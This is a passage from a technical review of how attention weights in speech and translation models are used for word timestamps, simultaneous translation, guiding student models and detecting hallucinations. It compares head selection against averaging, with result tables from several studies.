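With word pieces, the filter would give the sink the higher score. This may be why Yeh and colleagues reported an average over the upper half of the layers for word pieces, which they said performed better. However, scoring by rows alone, which should give sinks high scores even with characters, worked almost as well as the full score on TIMIT (80.5 against 80.7), so sinks that sharp are probably rare among Whisper's heads.

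### Accuracy at 50 and 100 milliseconds

Earlier studies often counted a boundary as correct if it was within 200 milliseconds of the true one, which can be as long as a short word. Yeh and colleagues used tolerances from 20 to 100 milliseconds. A predicted word counts as correct if it matches a true word and ends within the tolerance of that word's end. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. Except for WhisperX, which aligns Whisper's transcript with a second speech model, all the methods use the medium model's own attention or gradients:

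| Method | Text fed to decoder | TIMIT, 50 ms | TIMIT, 100 ms | LibriSpeech, 50 ms | LibriSpeech, 100 ms | AMI, 50 ms | AMI, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's fixed heads | Word pieces | 41.2 | 67.1 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 54.6 |
| Average of upper half of layers | Word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 | 62.5 | 87.3 | 47.1 | 67.8 |
| Gradient size | Word pieces | 63.2 | 86.6 | 53.4 | 79.4 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
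| WhisperX | – | 79.9 | 91.2 | 79.5 | 89.1 | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Ten filtered heads | Characters | 80.7 | 94.7 | 80.6 | 93.4 | 61.9 | 77.4 |
| Best single head, using true times | Word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 | 69.6 | 89.6 | 67.1 | 79.8 |
| Best single head, using true times | Characters | 90.4 | 96.3 | 85.4 | 95.4 | 75.2 | 83.1 |

The ten filtered heads beat every other label-free method except on AMI (meetings) at 50 milliseconds, where WhisperX is slightly ahead. Yeh and colleagues report that their method also leads in nearly all cases from 20 to 100 milliseconds. A conventional aligner, the Montreal Forced Aligner, scored 91.0 and 98.0 on TIMIT. The TIMIT results are the most trustworthy because the true times for LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and AMI came from conventional automatic aligners.

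*CrisperWhisper* is a version of Whisper that its developers fine-tuned to make certain heads match the true word times. It averages 15 fixed heads, selected on TIMIT. When CrisperWhisper's method and Yeh and colleagues' method both aligned CrisperWhisper's transcripts, CrisperWhisper's scored 74.0 on TIMIT, 76.7 on LibriSpeech and 64.9 on AMI at 50 milliseconds. Yeh and colleagues' method scored 83.3, 80.4 and 65.3 without extra training.

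Averaging 192 heads from the upper half of the decoder did much better than the hand-picked list that replaced it, which is perhaps the most surprising result. A poor choice of heads can evidently do worse than averaging. But the comparison may be unfair to OpenAI's code. Yeh and colleagues say the baselines follow the same general procedure as their own method, with only the heads changed. Unlike OpenAI's code, that procedure has no median filter, and it sharpens the weights differently. Zeyer and colleagues found an average error of only 49 milliseconds with selected heads in Whisper-large-v3. That is hard to reconcile with these low scores, though the model and recordings were different.

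On TIMIT at a 50-millisecond tolerance, using characters instead of word pieces raises the best single head's score from 76.0 to 90.4. The head was selected the same way in both rows, so the difference shows how much characters help. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because the best of 384 heads was picked using the correct timestamps, and a head can come out on top partly by luck. In Canary-1B, a speech model with a much smaller vocabulary, the best head scored 64.8 with word pieces and 63.8 with characters. Its tokens were already short, and each of its encoder outputs covers 80 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond tolerance is less than one frame. At 100 milliseconds, its score with characters rose to 84.1.

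These weights come from a second pass over a spelling that Whisper would not have produced itself, so they differ from the weights it used to choose the words. Better timing therefore does not make them a more faithful explanation of the transcript.

### How many heads, and in which layers

Yeh and colleagues also varied the number of heads that the filter kept, which gives a direct comparison with averaging everything. These are the F1 scores at 50 milliseconds:

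| | Top head | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | All 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 35.2 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 42.4 |
| AMI | 43.5 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 28.0 |

Averaging all the heads roughly halves the score. Keeping only the highest-scoring head also works poorly, and on TIMIT it is worse than averaging them all. The top head was never the best one for the recording in either dataset, though the top ten included the best one 77% of the time on TIMIT and 82.5% on AMI. Yeh and colleagues explain that several heads look like aligners but don't match the word boundaries. Averaging five or ten heads reduces the risk of relying on one of these.

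With word pieces, the 20 heads that were most often best on TIMIT tended to be in the upper half of the decoder. With characters, they showed no clear pattern, and some were in the lower half. A rule that chose heads by layer would miss those heads and might stop working with a different type of token.

Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing heads separately for each recording because they found no small set that always worked. But with characters, one set of 20 heads included the best head for 95% of the TIMIT recordings. They did not report a score for averaging those 20, so a better fixed list might do nearly as well as the filter.

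### Layers and heads for live translation

A live translation system has to decide, after each new piece of audio, whether it has enough to write the next word. Papi, Negri and Turchi (2023) proposed a rule for this called EDAtt, for models trained on complete recordings, in *Attention as a Guide for Simultaneous Speech Translation*. The system adds up the next token's attention weights on the last few frames and waits for more audio if the sum is too high. This requires only rough timing, because a word's exact starting point matters little as long as it is well before the end of the available audio.

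They compared the six decoder layers on English speech translated into German and Spanish. Layers 1 and 2 gave the worst translations for a given delay, and layer 3 was also weaker than the later layers except at the shortest delays. Layer 5 was best when the system could wait longer, but neither it nor layer 6 could get the delay down to about 1.2 seconds. Layer 4 could, so they chose it. Averaging all the layers did worse.

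Within layer 4, they compared the average of the eight heads with each head alone. The scores are in BLEU:

| | German, 1.2 s delay | German, 1.6 s | German, 2 s | Spanish, 1.2 s delay | Spanish, 1.6 s | Spanish, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 19.2 | 22.3 | 23.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 33.9 |
| Average of eight heads | 20.3 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

The average beats the best single head in every column, even though the best head varies from column to column. At a delay of 2 seconds the gain over the best head is tiny, but a badly chosen head would be about 3.5 points worse. Averaging the heads of one good layer is therefore a safe choice here. The comparison does not include averages of a few selected heads.

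*AlignAtt* (Papi, Turchi and Negri, 2023) replaced the sum with a simpler test, in which the system stops writing when the next token's most-attended frame is among the last few. Across eight target languages, AlignAtt scored up to 2 BLEU points higher than EDAtt. It also used layer 4 with all heads averaged, but only to make the comparison fair. The study did not compare layers, and a rule based on the highest weight may work best with a different layer than a rule based on a sum.

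Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to Whisper. They added up the weights of OpenAI's alignment heads, smoothed the result and stopped transcribing when the highest weight fell within 240 milliseconds of the end of the audio. They avoided dynamic time warping because it links each token's position to the others, so errors can accumulate. When audio arrived one second at a time, the word error rate of Whisper large-v2 was on average 3.65 points higher than with complete recordings. With Local Agreement, which waits until two successive transcripts agree, the increase was 6.90 points. Adding a small model that detects cut-off words reduced their method's increase to 2.34 points. Wang and colleagues did not try other heads, so the fixed list is good enough for this purpose but may not be the best choice.

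AlignAtt is still used. *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission* (Macháček and Polák, 2025) describes the system that performed best in that year's IWSLT competition for live speech translation, which combined AlignAtt with Whisper large-v3.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, adapted the method to Gemma-4 E4B, a decoder-only language model that translates a live transcript. Gemma has no cross-attention, so they used the self-attention from each new word of the translation to the transcript in the prompt. This is only analogous to the encoder-decoder case, because the self-attention weights are also spread over the instructions and the translation so far. On a set of test prompts, only about 17% of the weight fell on the transcript.

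For each language pair, they kept the eight heads (out of 336) whose highest weight most often fell on the right source word, according to alignments from another language model. These heads were concentrated late in the network. They compared them with all the heads in two ways, the second of which used English to German only:

| | Top 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source word, English to German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
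| Correct source word, English to Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Correct source word, English to Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| Translation quality (XCOMET-XL) | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Average delay, ignoring computing time | 1.96 s | 2.06 s |

Selecting heads improves word alignment by 22 to 28 points but hardly affects the translations. The stopping rule can tolerate many alignment errors, because pointing to the wrong word does no harm if that word and the correct one have both already arrived. In this system, the main benefit of using only eight heads was less computation.

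### Whether this contradicts the case for averaging

In their 2025 study of speech models, Papi and colleagues noted that timestamp methods often rely on a single layer or head, and suggested that averaging across layers and especially heads might make them more robust. They based this on correlations between attention and saliency maps, and did not test timestamps. The suggestion fails in Whisper medium if it means averaging everything, since ten filtered heads did far better there than all 384.

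The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because averaging heads helps in both. Papi and colleagues found that an average of heads usually beats a single head, and Yeh and colleagues' method, which is also an average, does far better with ten heads than with one. The remaining difference is that Yeh and colleagues remove the poor heads before averaging, which Papi and colleagues did not try.

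The targets also differ, because a timestamp has to mark the edges of the word whether or not the sounds there affected the prediction. Small shifts also lower the correlation much less than they hurt timestamp accuracy. Suppose a word covers three of a recording's ten 100-millisecond stretches, and the saliency map marks exactly those three. If attention also covers three stretches but starts one stretch late, the correlation is still 0.52, which is typical of Papi and colleagues' results. But if every word were 100 milliseconds late, every boundary would miss a 50-millisecond tolerance.

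Differences in processing may also explain some of the gap. Papi and colleagues' standardisation reduces the influence of sinks. Yeh and colleagues averaged the raw weights before adjusting each frame, so heads with sharp peaks in the wrong place could dominate the average of all 384. Whisper medium also has eight times as many heads as Papi and colleagues' smallest model, and a larger share of them may be useless for timing.

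No study has scored the same sets of heads in one model against both word boundaries and saliency maps. Such a study should compare the best single head, the average of each layer, the average of all layers and the ten filtered heads, using the same tokens and standardisation. If the filtered heads scored best on both measures, filtering would be the better general rule. If they scored best only on boundaries, the right choice would depend on whether the user wants to know when a word was spoken or what made the model write it. Yeh and colleagues' results also need two more rows, one for filtered heads with word pieces and one for the upper half of the layers with characters, to separate the benefit of choosing heads from that of spelling out the words.

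## Attention put to use: training a second model and detecting hallucinations

Two other applications use the whole attention pattern, whereas a timestamp depends only on where attention peaks. One gives a trained model's attention to a second model to guide its translation, and the other uses abnormal attention as a sign of hallucination. Researchers have also used guided translation to rank attribution methods, and attention placed near the top.

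### Giving a student model the map

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* starts from the idea that a good attribution map should help another model translate. The test has four steps:

1. Run a source sentence and its reference translation through a trained "teacher" model and compute a map with one score for each pair of source and target tokens.
2. Rescale each target token's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
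3. Train a new "student" model on the same sentences, with the maps built into its attention.
4. At test time, give the student a source sentence and its map, but not the reference, and score its translation in BLEU.

The teachers were Marian, which has six decoder layers, and mBART, a multilingual model with 12. Each student had Marian's architecture and learned to translate German, French or Arabic into English from 220,000 sentence pairs.

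The researchers combined the map E with the student's attention scores A (before the softmax) in four ways. Suppose that the student's scores for two source positions are 4 and 2, and that the map has values of 0 and 1:

| Operation | Formula | New scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | A | 4, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Addition | A + E | 4, 3 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Multiplication | A ⊙ E | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 |
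| Averaging | (A + E)/2 | 2, 1.5 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Replacement | E | 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.73 |

Multiplication consistently gave the best translations and averaging nearly always the worst. Multiplication probably works best because it lets the student amplify the map by learning larger scores of its own. With replacement, the highest-scoring token can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the lowest, so if a map for a 30-token sentence has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the top token gets only about 9% of the attention.

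These are the BLEU scores with multiplication:

| Attribution method | Marian: German | Marian: French | Marian: Arabic | mBART: German | mBART: French | mBART: Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
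| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Value zeroing, a perturbation method, sets one token's value vector to zero, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the resulting representation changes. Value zeroing and attention rank in the top two in every column, and layer gradient × activation always ranks third.

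Attention from mBART is less robust than the table suggests. For German, the other three operations gave scores between 24.2 and 25.0, worse than using no map. The researchers observed that mBART puts most of its attention on the last source token whatever it is translating. After rescaling, that token has a value of 1 in every column, while the informative tokens have values near 0 that only multiplication can amplify. Value zeroing on the same model scored at least 40.4 with every operation. If the last token's value vector is short, as Kobayashi and colleagues would predict, removing it changes little, so value zeroing gives it a low score.

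### Maps averaged over every layer and head

The researchers averaged cross-attention over all layers and heads to make the attention maps, and also averaged value zeroing over all layers. They did not try single layers, and they describe their procedure as coarse. The results therefore support averaged attention as a training signal, but don't show that averaging helps. Marian's fifth layer alone, or a few selected heads, might have worked better.

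The closest thing to a comparison of layers comes from two gradient methods that use the same formula. Input × gradient applies it to the input words, while layer gradient × activation applies it to the output of the last encoder layer. Using the encoder output raised BLEU by 3.4 to 5.8 points. Cross-attention weights also apply to encoder outputs, so part of attention's lead over the other gradient methods may come from measuring relevance there.

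Marian's attention may have had another advantage. If the teachers were trained with guided alignment, as most of the Helsinki group's models apparently were, their attention maps would contain alignment information that an ordinary model's attention might lack.

In *Align-to-Distill*, by Jin, Son and colleagues, the student learns during training which of the teacher's heads each of its own heads should match, so the method doesn't need a fixed rule for choosing teacher layers.

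### How much of the translation the map reveals

Gains of 20 to 30 BLEU points are far larger than better training would normally give a student model. The likely reason is that the map contains information about the reference translation, which the teacher had access to when the researchers computed the map.

Suppose the source is *Haus am See*. If the reference is "house by the lake", the map has four columns, which peak on *Haus*, *am*, *am* and *See*. If the reference is "lake house", it has two columns, which peak on *See* and *Haus*. Both translations are acceptable, but the map gives the student information about which one will get the higher BLEU score. A sharper map provides more of this information, whether or not it describes how the teacher works.

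The researchers acknowledge that this is an "oracle" setting and use the scores only to compare methods. But the comparison is fair only if every method reveals the reference equally well. Their control experiments don't test this, because neither the random maps nor the nearly diagonal ones contain information about the word order of a particular reference. The random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and the nearly diagonal ones by 3 to 4, which shows that not just any pattern improves the score.

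A forerunner by three of the same researchers comes closer to a test. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, built maps from grammar alone, with a 1 wherever a source word and a target word were the same part of speech and a 0 elsewhere. They multiplied these into the student's attention in the same way as attribution maps, from which they had kept only the highest score in each row. The BLEU scores were:

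| Language pair | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value zeroing | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German–English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English–Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

The part-of-speech maps beat every attribution method for two of the four pairs. They were made without a translation model, so they cannot be faithful to one, but they do provide the grammatical outline of the reference. This is strong evidence that a map can be very useful to a student without explaining anything about a teacher, although the part-of-speech maps had the advantage of marking several matches per row.

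All the results above come from putting the maps into the encoder's self-attention, which relates source positions to one another. A map's columns stand for target positions, so in the encoder they give hints about where each source word belongs in the translation. The 2026 study suggests that this placement may work because it makes information about the future translation available to the whole source sequence, which would be a leak.

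Applying the maps in cross-attention mostly lowered BLEU, although cross-attention seems the natural place for a map from source to target. Multiplying in the attention maps changed BLEU by −0.2 for German, −7.2 for French and −14.5 for Arabic. The largest gain for any method was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients on French. The researchers suspect that the student's translation drifts from the reference while the map stays fixed, so one extra word misaligns every later column. That is plausible, but it means that a method's rank depends on where the map is applied, which is a drawback in a measure of explanation quality.

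The researchers also ran a version meant to measure faithfulness. They replaced the reference with the teacher's own translation, computed the map for that translation, and scored how closely the student reproduced it. With multiplication, attention raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4 for German, from 53.4 to 82.9 for French and from 59.5 to 81.6 for Arabic. Value zeroing did about as well, and GradientSHAP was again the weakest. The teacher's translation is a better target than the reference, since a faithful explanation should be about what the teacher wrote. But the map still depends on the text that the student has to guess. Supplying maps during training and withholding them at test time would stop them from leaking information about that text during the test.

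### Attention maps are the easiest to imitate

To find out why some maps help more, the researchers trained another small transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct the teacher's map from a sentence and its translation. For each target token, they measured how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens the Attributor identified correctly. Across the attribution methods, this overlap correlated with the student's BLEU score at 0.88 to 0.97. Attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct.

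The researchers conclude that the student benefits from what it can imitate. If so, the test favours attention for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. The Attributor produces its maps with cross-attention, so it is well suited to copying maps that also came from cross-attention. A faithful map might be harder to copy. For example, if *König* led the teacher to output "castle" rather than "lock", a faithful map would assign some relevance to *König*, and its pattern would be less regular than that of a map that always pairs "castle" with *Schloss*.

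Maps that are easier to imitate could also be better maps. Noise is impossible to predict, so a noisy gradient map would be both hard to reconstruct and unhelpful. The correlations can't separate these explanations, and each correlation is based on only eight methods, with attention and value zeroing far ahead of the others. The study is good evidence that averaged attention contains a lot of information about which source and target words belong together, but weak evidence that attention explains the teacher's predictions better than gradients do.

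### Measuring abnormal attention by transport distance

Hallucination detection relies on a weaker assumption about attention. Attention patterns only have to differ between good and bad translations, even if they don't explain any particular word.

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) used about 3,400 German–English translations that a six-layer model had produced and human annotators had checked for hallucinations. Some hallucinations were fully detached from the source. For example, the model translated a sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Others were strongly but not fully detached, or repeated a phrase over and over.

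Earlier work had found that attention during hallucinations often settles on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation and the end marker. One way to detect this is to measure how far the attention is from being evenly spread. Transport distance treats two sets of weights as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For positions in a line, it is

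$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \sum_k \left| \sum_{j\le k}\mu_j - \sum_{j\le k}\nu_j \right|.$$

Suppose a source has four tokens and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, compared with 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for even weights. The differences add up to 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.9. If the 0.7 were on the third token instead, the distance would be only 0.6, because less weight would have to be moved across the whole sentence. This measure is therefore especially sensitive to attention concentrated at the end, where the final punctuation and the end marker are.

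When Guerreiro and colleagues compared attention with even weights, they counted only how much weight has to move, not how far, so both sets of weights above score 0.45. Their second detector compares a translation's attention with that of good translations of similar length, and it also accounts for how far the weight has to move. Both detectors use the last decoder layer, with its heads averaged.

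### Detection by layer, and the order of averaging

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, extended the analysis to all six layers. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen translation without hallucination. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means the score tends to rate hallucinations as less suspicious than other translations.

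For fully detached hallucinations, the distance from even attention had an AUROC of 0.584 in layer 1, above 0.93 in layers 2 to 5, and 0.750 in layer 6. Layer 3 was the best, at 0.946. (The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 5.) The middle layers probably all work because attention moves along the source in a good translation, whether a layer tracks the word just written or the word to come, and barely moves in a fully detached one.

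These results seem to favour the middle layers over the last one, but the earlier detector did very well with the last layer:

| Detector | Attention used | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from even attention (2022) | Last layer | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Distance from even attention (2026) | Last layer | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Distance from even attention (2026) | Best single layer | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
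| Distance from even attention (2026) | Scores averaged over six layers | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Consistency of the peak (2026) | Scores averaged over six layers | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Distance from good translations (2022) | Last layer | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Both 2022 detectors combined | Last layer | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ALTI+ | None directly | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| The model's own probability | None | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
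| LaBSE, a separate sentence-similarity model | None | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The two studies grouped the translations slightly differently, so small differences between their rows mean little. But the last layer's drop from 0.96 to 0.75 is probably too large to come from the grouping. The order of averaging is a better explanation. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the attention over all the steps of a translation, then measured the average's distance from even weights. Onyshchuk and colleagues measured the distance at each step, then averaged the distances.

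Take a source with four tokens and a translation with four steps. In a good translation, suppose that each step puts all its weight on a different token, and in a hallucination, that every step puts all its weight on the end marker. The transport distances are:

| Order of averaging | Good translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each step, then average | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Average the steps, then measure | 0 | 1.5 |

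Measuring each step separately can barely distinguish sharp attention that moves from sharp attention that stays in place. This problem affects the last layer most, because its attention is the most concentrated even in good translations (an average distance of 0.328, against 0.338 in hallucinations). The poor result for layer 6 in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against using the last layer for detection. Applying the 2022 procedure to every layer would show which is best.

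The new detector in the 2026 study checks whether attention is stuck on one source position. It records the position with the highest weight at each step and computes the entropy of those positions, which is 0 if the position never changes and higher if it varies. Averaging the scores over all six layers gives an AUROC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations, the highest in that study. Layer 3 alone reaches 0.955, so averaging does not lower AUROC here. For the score based on distance from even attention, averaging lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on fully detached hallucinations but by 0.10 on repetitive translations, where the last layer's scores go in the wrong direction.

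Attention to the end marker and punctuation makes word alignments worse, but it helps detect hallucinations. Filtering it out, as Mutisya and Mugane recommend, would remove much of the signal. This signal is also consistent with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the source contributes less during hallucinations. Their ALTI+ scores detect fully detached hallucinations slightly better than any of the attention scores.

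The model's own probability for its translation detects the easy cases as well as attention does. The harder cases are still a problem. To catch 90% of all hallucinations, the combined 2022 detector would wrongly flag 48% of the other translations, compared with 59% for the model's probability and 27% for LaBSE. The combined detector also misses outputs that copy the German source, because attention then moves from word to word in order and looks normal.

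### T5: concentrated layers and important layers

Onyshchuk and colleagues also examined T5-base, an encoder-decoder model with 12 decoder layers, as it summarised news articles. Attention was most concentrated in layer 3, with a median distance of 0.161 from even weights. It was nearly as concentrated in layer 9, at 0.156, and among the least concentrated in layer 12, at 0.071.

They then removed one layer at a time and scored the summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The full model scored 24.94. Removing layer 12 lowered the score the most, by 0.96, while removing layer 3, the most concentrated layer, lowered it by 0.45. Concentration didn't predict summary quality either, because it was similar for good and poor summaries at every layer.

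The ranking of the layers is uncertain because it comes from only 50 articles. Removing layer 11 improved the score by 0.88 points, almost as much as removing layer 12 reduced it. Removing layer 2 alone lowered the score by 0.64 points, but removing layers 1 and 2 together lowered it by only 0.07. Differences of this size could easily be noise. The drop of 4.47 points after removing layers 1 to 3 together is more convincing. But a layer can be important for reasons other than its cross-attention.

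### Summaries that attend to the right words and misstate them

To test the detector on summaries, Onyshchuk and colleagues used AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the article, with 558 from CNN/DailyMail and 558 from XSum. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries that the detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%:

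| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check facts | 69.9% | 74.3% |

Even 57% is inflated, because the threshold was the one that worked best on the same summaries. Only about 57 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries are unfaithful. With so few, and with the threshold chosen this way, a score unrelated to faithfulness would by a standard approximation average about 54%, and would reach 57.2% or more about one time in eight. A classifier trained on attention features from CNN/DailyMail scored 44.2% on XSum, which is worse than guessing.

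Part of the problem may be that T5 didn't write most of these summaries. AggreFact collects the output of various systems, so the attention shows how T5 processes a summary, not how another model made a mistake. In the translation study, the attention came from the model that produced the hallucinations.

Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the weak results to a different kind of error. In a detached translation, the model fails to retrieve the right information from the source, whereas in an unfaithful summary it often retrieves the right information and then misuses it. Suppose an article says "The council rejected the plan" and the summary says "The council approved the plan". When the model writes "approved", it may well put most of its attention on "rejected", which is the right word to consult, but later computation turns the retrieved vector into the wrong verb. Similarly, if "Lee beat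 Cho" becomes "Cho beat Lee", the model can attend to the correct name at every step and still reverse the result.

Faithful summaries can also have unusual attention. XSum summaries are single sentences that condense a whole article, so one word may draw on several passages, and spread-out attention is not a sign of error. Choosing a better layer or average might improve detection a little, but it can't reveal an error that leaves the attention pattern unchanged.
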